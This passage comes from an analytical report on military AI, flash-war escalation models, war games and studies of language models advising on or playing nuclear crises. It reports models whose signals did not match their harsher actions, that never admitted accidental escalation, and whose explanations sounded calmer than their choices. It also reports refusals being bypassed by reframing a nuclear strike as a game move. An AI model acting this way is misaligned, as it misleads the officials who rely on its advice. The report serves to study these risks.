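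On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that under a memo of 30 November the Pentagon is to choose a commander by 7 January and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The army is creating its own command for autonomous systems and wants to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, among others, no later than fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

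The joint command is still a plan. The president can create it without Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported weak support in Congress for including the command in the annual defence bill.

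The memo's stated mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in great numbers while "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive weapons with inexpensive ones. It does not call for removing human approval. The Pentagon also uses "autonomous" loosely, to include drones piloted by people on the ground. US policy still requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous systems, though critics cited in The Cipher Brief fear that the speed of machine warfare could eliminate this safeguard. The new command is therefore better evidence of pressure to build many drones than of a decision to let them fire unchecked, but that pressure could lead to such a decision. Scharre disputes that there is an AI arms race in spending, since AI takes only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He sees a contest over which military can adopt the technology best.

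The war in Ukraine gives a better idea of what works in combat. Human pilots have flown most small attack drones there by video feed. Both sides jam the signal, so some drones carry software that stays locked on the target the pilot chose and steers the drone through the last few hundred metres after the link fails. In early December 2026 a former Ukrainian adviser said that drones still lacked full autonomy, according to Defense Daily.

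Looking only at the drone may miss where people delegate decisions to machines. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the military definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that selects targets and directs forces, which Ukraine and Russia have already fielded. This is compatible with the adviser's view. If software proposes a target, assigns a drone to it and gives the pilot a few seconds to object, the drone isn't fully autonomous, but the pilot plays very little part in choosing the target.

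### Flash war and the crash of 6 May 2010

A side that delegates decisions to machines can launch a bad strike, but a flash war needs automated systems on both sides. Defense One had used the term by April 2015, and Scharre developed the idea in Foreign Policy (2018). The usual model is a stock-market crash.

On 6 May 2010, an American fund company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the stock market. Its program aimed to sell 75,000 contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began trading them with one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. American regulators later found that in one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders exchanged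 more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more.

The Dow Jones index was down by about 9 per cent at its lowest point, and it regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. No trader had wanted a crash, and the trading programs had largely worked as designed. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which pause trading when a price moves too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests similar safeguards for military AI.

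Scharre's main worry is that battlefields lack the safeguards of a stock exchange. An exchange can halt both buyers and sellers, and after the 2010 crash the exchanges cancelled thousands of the strangest trades. Nobody can halt two opposing navies at once or undo the sinking of a ship. In other ways, a flash war is harder to start than a flash crash. Trading firms had given their programs full authority to trade, but no government is known to have given software comparable authority to attack another great power. Missiles also take time to reach their targets, and ships carry a limited number of them.

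### When each reply is larger than the last

Another model for flash war, which Defense One also used, is a price war on Amazon. In 2011 two booksellers were selling the same textbook on fly genetics. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by roughly 1.27, until the book cost more than $23 million. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so this took weeks, and apparently neither seller checked the prices for most of that time.

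The same arithmetic applies to blows in a conflict. Suppose each side answers every blow with one *r* times as large. After *n* replies, the latest blow is *r* to the power *n* times the size of the first.

| Size of each reply compared with the last blow | After 5 replies | After 10 replies | After 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 times | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |

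If each reply is 0.8 times the size of the blow before it, the exchange dies out, and all the blows together never add up to more than five times the first. If each reply is 1.2 times the size, the blows grow about 38-fold in 20 replies. A first blow of three missiles would lead to a twentieth reply of about 115, and the two sides would have fired around 675 in all. Real fleets would soon run short of missiles, so the model describes only the early part of a war.

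Speed doesn't appear in the calculation, so the last of 20 blows is the same size whether each reply takes a week or two seconds. But 20 weekly replies take nearly five months, which gives leaders time to step in and lower *r*. They can't do that when all 20 replies take 40 seconds. If leaders lower *r* from 1.2 to 0.8 after the fifth reply, the blows peak at 2.5 times the size of the first and fall to less than a tenth of it by the twentieth reply.

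Automation could make things safer, because a programmer can set *r* below 1 and anger won't raise it. But this depends on both sides measuring damage in the same way. If each side programs its systems to answer with 0.8 times the damage it has suffered, but counts that damage as 1.5 times what the attacker thinks it inflicted, the real multiplier is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the conflict escalates while both governments believe they are calming it.

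### What states would have to automate

For such an exchange to happen between states without human involvement, software on each side would have to detect an attack, decide who was responsible, choose to retaliate and fire at something belonging to the other state. Today's automatic defences mostly detect an incoming weapon and shoot it down. The biggest missing step is the choice to retaliate, which governments have good reasons to keep for themselves.

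Governments could still give up some control to machines without ever deciding to automate war. Garcia warns that leaders in a fast crisis may feel compelled to authorise responses in advance, before they fully understand the situation. A government might tell its fleet to return fire at any ship or drone that attacks it. If software then identifies the attacker and aims the weapons, and the other fleet has similar orders, the two fleets could exchange fire without anyone deciding on each response.

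A flash war that began this way would probably start small. Ships and drones in one stretch of sea might fight for several minutes, until one side ran out of missiles or someone switched the systems off. To become a catastrophe, the fighting would have to spread to more forces and finally to nuclear weapons, and people would probably still decide whether to escalate. By then sailors would be dead, and the people deciding would have little idea who had started the fighting. Much therefore depends on how people react to losing machines and to losing crews, and researchers have used war games to study both.

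### RAND's thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a war game set in a future where China is the dominant power in East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and all of them have AI and autonomous systems. Fukuda's article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the players' moves.

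The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. On its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When that failed, China turned to submarines and drones and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States replied by sinking a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, causing casualties, and the fleets withdrew. When the game ended, the American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

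Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the first human deaths made it "a different game", which corresponds to a jump in the reaction model's multiplier.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But the moves Fukuda describes look more like a crisis that builds step by step than a flash war, and the sinking of the submarine was a deliberate choice. Fukuda attributes much of the escalation to two other causes: the Americans could not tell what the AI-directed blockade meant, and the Chinese side found it easy to attack machines with nobody aboard.

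In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at the front, while China left more decisions to AI and had more people at the front. RAND considered the first combination less likely to escalate, but it left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves. They had kept the human check while their rival loosened it, which is the position that scores 1 in the delegation game. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, so a state may delegate partly to frighten its rival. The Chinese side responded calmly to the autonomous missile defences, which suggests that this doesn't always work.

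### Lin-Greenberg's drones

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested one part of this more carefully in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He ran the same game seven times with 28 people who had military experience. Each team of three to five played American military planners helping Dakastan, a fictional ally, in a dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft, and the team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams, chosen at random, heard that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three heard that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

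All three teams that lost a crewed plane proposed retaliatory military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. One of those four moved its flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed fighter escorts for future drones and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Three of the four held back even though they worried about looking weak.

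Seven games is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be pure luck. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever kind of aircraft they lost, the chance that all three would end up in the crewed group was 1 in 35. A survey experiment with military officers also supported the finding.

Some real events suggest that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference".

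Drones can also encourage risk-taking. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that leaders are more willing to send drones into disputes because they stand to lose only a machine. If drones made clashes three times as common and halved the chance that each one escalated, the number of escalations would still rise by half. Lin-Greenberg also expects countries to show less restraint if a rival keeps shooting down their drones, especially countries that have few drones.

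### What small games can tell

The two studies agree more than they first seem to. Lin-Greenberg found restraint when people made the decisions and only a machine was lost, and RAND's report also rated that combination the safest. In the RAND game, escalation became much harder to contain once a crew had died. Both results suggest that removing people from the aircraft can lower *r*, but they don't show that removing people from the decision has the same effect. Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, and the teams had half an hour to talk.

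War games can reveal possibilities that planners had missed, such as an AI-directed blockade that the other side can't interpret, but they are a poor guide to how often something would happen. RAND's scenario had one outcome, and different players might have let the submarine go. Lin-Greenberg's repeated games allow a fair comparison between drones and crewed planes, but no opposing team could retaliate, so each game covered only a single reply. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than in a real crisis.

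Larger and better-controlled games would help with some of this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, for example, put experienced players through randomised crises in which they were unsure how much their rival used AI. But people made the moves, so such games can't show how two navies' software would react to each other in 40 seconds. Testing that would require connecting the actual systems, and no government will share its code with a rival. Each government can test its own software against a guess at the other's, but the guess will be least reliable about the settings that the rival changes once a war begins.

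## Do language models recommend escalation?

People made the moves in those games, but staff officers can now ask a language model what to do next. Models that researchers put in charge of imaginary countries have usually escalated, and in one tournament they crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly every game. When researchers asked for recommendations instead, the models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, though some recommended nuclear threats in about a fifth of their answers. Nobody proposes letting a chatbot order a nuclear strike, so the studies of recommendations are closer to how armed forces might use these systems.

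Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five models escalated in patterns that were hard to predict, and the escalation sometimes ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

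*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did, but they differed on the others and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or that they were aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices.

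### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. One country had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a far larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

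In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and then chose its own. Both sides moved at the same time. Each move combined a public signal of what the country intended with a private action, and the two didn't have to match. The actions formed a 30-step ladder, which Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight steps were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven ran from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, from a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

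Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps harsher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

The models used differences between what they signalled and what they did to their advantage. At the lower levels of the escalation ladder, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but most of its harsher actions went further than it had signalled. Payne's rules allowed bluffing, so we can't tell from this whether a model would deceive for aims of its own.

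### What the 95 per cent measured

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached the part of the ladder where the use of tactical nuclear weapons begins, which are weapons for attacking military targets on or near a battlefield. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities.

| Model | Crossed the tactical threshold | Reached a strategic threat | Reached strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
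|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages count each model's 14 appearances, with a game against its own copy counting as two, and the wins leave those games out.

Accounts of the study disagree about what the 95 per cent figure refers to. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, says models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as writing that tactical nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all the games. The paper gives 95 per cent both for games with tactical use and for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which may explain the disagreement.

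The figure for nuclear use may also be slightly too high. Payne counts every action at or above the step for a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher steps are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a country made such a threat without the full consequences of nuclear war, so the number of games with an actual nuclear attack may be a little under 20.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the accident rule, once after choosing a final warning and once after choosing several tactical strikes. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticised the press coverage by pointing out that its own headline described the results just as accurately.

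Payne also reports that 86 per cent of games contained an unintended escalation. The software caused these accidents at random, so the figure is not a failure rate for the models. If every nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one, however wisely the models play. The models' behaviour after the accidents is more worrying. Payne prompted them to consider telling the opponent, but none ever described an escalation as a mistake. They also tended to treat the opponent's accidents as deliberate.

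### Threats, concessions and deadlines

Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response, and after 18 per cent of actions at or above the tactical threshold. The 25 per cent figure covers signals and threats as well as nuclear use, although Axios reported it as the rate for use. An appendix to the paper gives a lower rate after tactical use, 4 cases in 28 (about 14 per cent), apparently from a narrower count.

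No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, however badly it was losing. Opponents that de-escalated only became less violent. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves.

Deadlines changed the results. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 usually held back in open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model, but it won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all its deadline games. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint did not anticipate its sudden late attacks.

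GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and none of those wins came in the four open-ended games. If the wins had fallen at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 33, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline games also described graver dangers. In one scenario, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch, that the side striking first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story.

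A simpler experiment does separate them. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two models repeatedly choose either to attack or to do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma between the two rival states, except that defecting means attacking instead of dropping the human check. Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, ran 320 games with four models, using four versions of the rules.

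In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in war. Every game had a limit of ten rounds, but Chupilkin didn't tell the models this. When Chupilkin did tell them, all the games ended in war, and three-quarters of these wars began in the first round. The models' written reasoning often followed a standard argument from game theory. In round ten, keeping the peace brings no later benefit, so both sides should attack. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they have no reason to keep the peace then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

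Adding a third player raised the share of games ending in war to 81.3 per cent, while letting two players send each other public messages cut it to 42.5 per cent. The share also varied by model. Across all four versions of the game, 96.3 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in war. Anthropic's Sonnet had no wars in the basic game, but always went to war when it knew which round would be the last.

Real governments don't know which round will be the last, and they face the consequences afterward. But crises have deadlines too, such as ultimatums or approaching bad weather. If an officer tells a chatbot "we have 12 hours to decide", the deadline may change the advice it gives.

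### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules gave territory to the side that chose the harsher action, in proportion to how much harsher it was, so a side that made a concession usually lost ground. Threats against cities moved little territory unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon, which made an early tactical strike more valuable. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths. The scenarios also emphasized the harm from backing down, such as allies changing sides, and offered no reward for compromise. A human player who cared only about winning might well have used nuclear weapons too.

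That can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the scenario about an imminent enemy launch, Gemini started an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In the same scenario, Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions, citing significant gaps in its military intelligence, and still won.

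Other games have turned out more peacefully. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. After reading Rivera and Payne, they expected escalation. The countries carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson argue that nobody yet knows where escalation by AI comes from, and that it could be the model, the story, the scoring or the wording of the question.

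Whether a model answers can depend on phrasing alone. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models tested took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called oranium. Only one side in the game had nuclear weapons, and it could win by launching them. Some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

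This makes the games harder to interpret, since a model may treat a launch in a game about oranium as no more serious than a capture in chess. It also makes refusals a less reliable safeguard, because military planners often work through exercises and invented scenarios and could get past a refusal without meaning to.

### When models advise instead of play

The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), in which models gave advice on 151 scenarios written by two international relations scholars. Half the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional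 force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models were not playing against an opponent or for a score.

The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues see this as consistent with the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but they worry that models that recommend nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal.

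GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It crossed the tactical threshold in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers here. Part of the difference arises because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that independently chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length. The rest of the gap probably arises because the model faced an opponent who escalated, a score to win and, in many games, a deadline. A model advising in a real, long crisis would face at least the escalating opponent, so the low rate for single answers may understate the risk.

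The advice was also inconsistent, so two officers who asked the same model the same question could get conflicting recommendations. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 per cent.

Changing the country that the models advised affected their recommendations more than adding alarming sentences did. On average, models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for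 DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models.

The multiple-choice format makes answers easy to compare, but it probably makes the models look somewhat cruder than they are. A good human adviser might have rejected all five options and asked for more information, or suggested calling the allies first. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and mostly proposed mixtures instead, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

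### Would people do better?

Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to human experts, so their results don't show whether the models were more or less aggressive than the staff they might assist. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a model's advice would make nuclear threats more or less common. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in a share *m* of crises, officials on their own would make one in a share *h*, and they follow the model in a share *w* of cases. Threats then occur in *h* + *w*(*m* − *h*) of crises. If *m* is 20 per cent and *w* is 30 per cent, the model raises the rate to 13 per cent when *h* is 10 per cent, but lowers it to 27 per cent when *h* is 30 per cent.

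*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with humans, though the humans were students. The researchers took four simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire from courses at American universities, and gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that the students had received. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each list had three to six actions, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

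The second round was not a fair comparison, however, because the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. According to the published prompt, the models had to answer for both rounds at once, so they had to plan their second-round choices without seeing those results.

Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, with the students somewhere in the middle of the models. Part of the rise could reflect which actions were available as the crises got worse. Human players have escalated in other games too, as Lin-Greenberg's teams did after losing a crewed plane. Escalation in a game is therefore not by itself evidence that a model is more warlike than a person.

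All six models gave explanations that emphasized stability, cooperation and avoiding escalation, even as their actions became more severe, so someone who judged the advice by its tone would have thought it milder than it was.

In real crises, leaders have been more restrained than players in games, as no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But their advisers have sometimes recommended escalation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, America's most senior military officers urged President Kennedy to bomb Cuba and then invade it, but he chose a blockade. When an adviser recommends escalation, the outcome depends a great deal on whether the leader has other advice. None of these experiments tested whether a model's recommendations changed officials' minds during a crisis.

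Newer models have replaced all those in Payne's tournament, but greater ability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including some designed to reason at length, in which better reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues' results are more mixed. GPT-3.5 was quicker to fire on Chinese vessels than the later GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it matched the human experts on more of the 21 actions. Most studies use different games, so their results don't establish a trend.

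### Ways to reduce escalation

Some of the tendency to escalate is easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated one of Rivera's scenarios with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They chose it as a hard test because its developer had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers. They ran the simulation ten times for each change they tested and scored every country's actions on a scale from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack.

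| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reduce randomness by half | 3.96 | 38% |
| Remove nearly all randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature, the randomness setting, controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. The requests to write about de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Making the model write about de-escalation seems to have helped more than giving it facts about the subject.

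Elbaum and Panter's results justify the conclusion that careless use of language models makes escalation worse, but not their stronger conclusion that calls to restrict the models in national security are premature. They tested one small model, and the countries it controlled still escalated over the 14 days under every setting. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation request, but the ten original runs had included only about six. A hard-line official could also reverse the method by asking the model to think about ways to show strength. Elbaum and Panter say the aim should be to match the advice to users' needs, because some escalation is desirable.

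Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is good. Jensen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement they found would probably disappear at a lower setting. The officers who got conflicting advice would then get the same advice, even if it was bad.

### When many advisers use the same model

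Like warning systems, advisers are a good check on one another only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a president has five advisers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly recommending an attack. The chance that at least three of them do so is less than 1 per cent. If all five instead take their view from one model that gives them the same answer and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance is 10 per cent.

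In practice the advisers would phrase their questions differently, and an unstable model would give them different answers, but a general bias in the model would still affect them all. If a model recommends nuclear threats twice as often as it should, more advisers will receive that recommendation. A more consistent model would give the same wrong answer to more of them. Gemini gave the same answer all five times to 72 per cent of the escalation questions, more than any other model that Jensen and colleagues tested, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

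Using models from several companies would help in this case. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of the eight models they tested, and in 27 of the 28 pairs the two models gave significantly different recommendations on escalation. But models can also share tendencies. The six models that Solopova and colleagues tested agreed with one another slightly more than the combined group of models and students did.

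An army could also use a single model at several points in the process. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI, and found that the AI could keep putting pressure on the human players. An army might train its officers against such an opponent, then use the same model to predict Russia's response in a real crisis and to draft the options. If the model wrongly represents Russia as never backing down, the officers' experience, the forecast and the options will all contain that error.

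Rivals might consult the same model. Payne's games between identical models suggest that this could lead to either restraint or rapid escalation. Two copies of GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear use for 40 turns, while two copies of Claude escalated so fast that one had won by turn seven.

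## Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

In one of Payne's scenarios, each leader heard that the side striking first would probably survive. Nuclear powers have spent decades trying to keep their rivals from believing this, mainly by protecting their own ability to retaliate after a first strike. AI could weaken that protection by helping an attacker find weapons that rely on staying hidden. A frightened or aggressive government might also be tempted to let AI decide whether to launch.

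### How AI could help find hidden missiles

States protect their missiles by hardening or hiding them. Satellites can easily photograph a silo, which is a reinforced shaft in the ground, so it has to be strong enough to survive a near miss. Mobile launchers are heavy trucks that can leave their bases and shelter in tunnels or forests, and submarines hide in the open ocean. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that both methods were losing their value, because missiles had become accurate enough to destroy hardened silos and better sensors were exposing hidden weapons.

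AI adds to the second of these trends because it can examine the data that sensors collect, which is now far more than people can get through. A radar satellite can photograph a road network at night and through cloud, but someone still has to notice the one truck that wasn't there yesterday. Software can compare every new picture with the last one, then check the same place for radio traffic, tyre tracks and guards. Suppose a truck of the right size has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a missile launcher, and each of those clues is ten times as likely to appear near a launcher as near an ordinary truck. If the clues are independent, finding all three raises the chance that the truck is a launcher to about 50 per cent.

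War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) explained how drones with AI software could search large and dangerous areas and alert commanders when missile launchers moved. In the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before American drones circling overhead could find and destroy them, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

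Navies hunt submarines mainly by listening, because sound travels much further through seawater than light or radio waves do. AI could help separate faint machinery noise from the sounds of waves, whales and merchant ships. This capability is a danger to American submarines as well as Chinese ones. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) cites a study which found that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual goal of tracking US submarines around the world.

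An attacker might not need nuclear weapons to destroy what it finds. Chinese experts have long feared that accurate conventional weapons could threaten their country's nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A leader who would never order a nuclear first strike might order a conventional one, although the country losing its missiles might not treat the two differently.

### How many launchers would survive?

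Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, each with one missile and one warhead. An attack destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none does is *p* to the power 100. The last two columns of the table add a missile defence that stops 80 per cent of the missiles fired in retaliation.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Average number of warheads that get through the defence | Chance that none gets through |
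|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 2 | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 1 in 170 | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker without a missile defence who has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has almost no hope of escaping retaliation. Even if that chance is 99 per cent, at least one missile survives in 63 attacks out of 100, and one warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city. To have an even chance of destroying every launcher, the attacker needs a 99.3 per cent chance of destroying each one.

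Missile defence is more effective against the few missiles left after a first strike than against a full arsenal. By 2025 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles. That is hardly any protection against 100 missiles, but it is enough to engage the ten left after a strike that destroyed 90 of them. In January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Even if Washington describes it as purely defensive, Chinese planners have to consider how well it would work against the missiles they had left after an American attack.

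### When hiding places fail together

The figures in the table assume that finding one launcher doesn't help the attacker find the others. But launchers of the same type share weaknesses. If AI learns to recognise the heat of their engines or the pattern of their radio messages, it may expose nearly all of them at once.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has secretly made such a breakthrough, which gives it a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. Without the breakthrough, that chance is 88.9 per cent. The average across both cases is still 90 per cent, so ten launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 1 in 38,000 to about 9 per cent, which is more than 3,000 times as high. The attacker may also know whether the breakthrough has worked, because it can practise tracking the launchers in peacetime, while the defender may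 have no way to find out.

Submarines are even more exposed to a shared failure. China has six ballistic missile submarines with 12 missiles each, so an attacker would need to find only six vessels to destroy 72 missiles, and any in port would be easy to find. A country can protect itself by relying on several kinds of weapon that would fail for different reasons.

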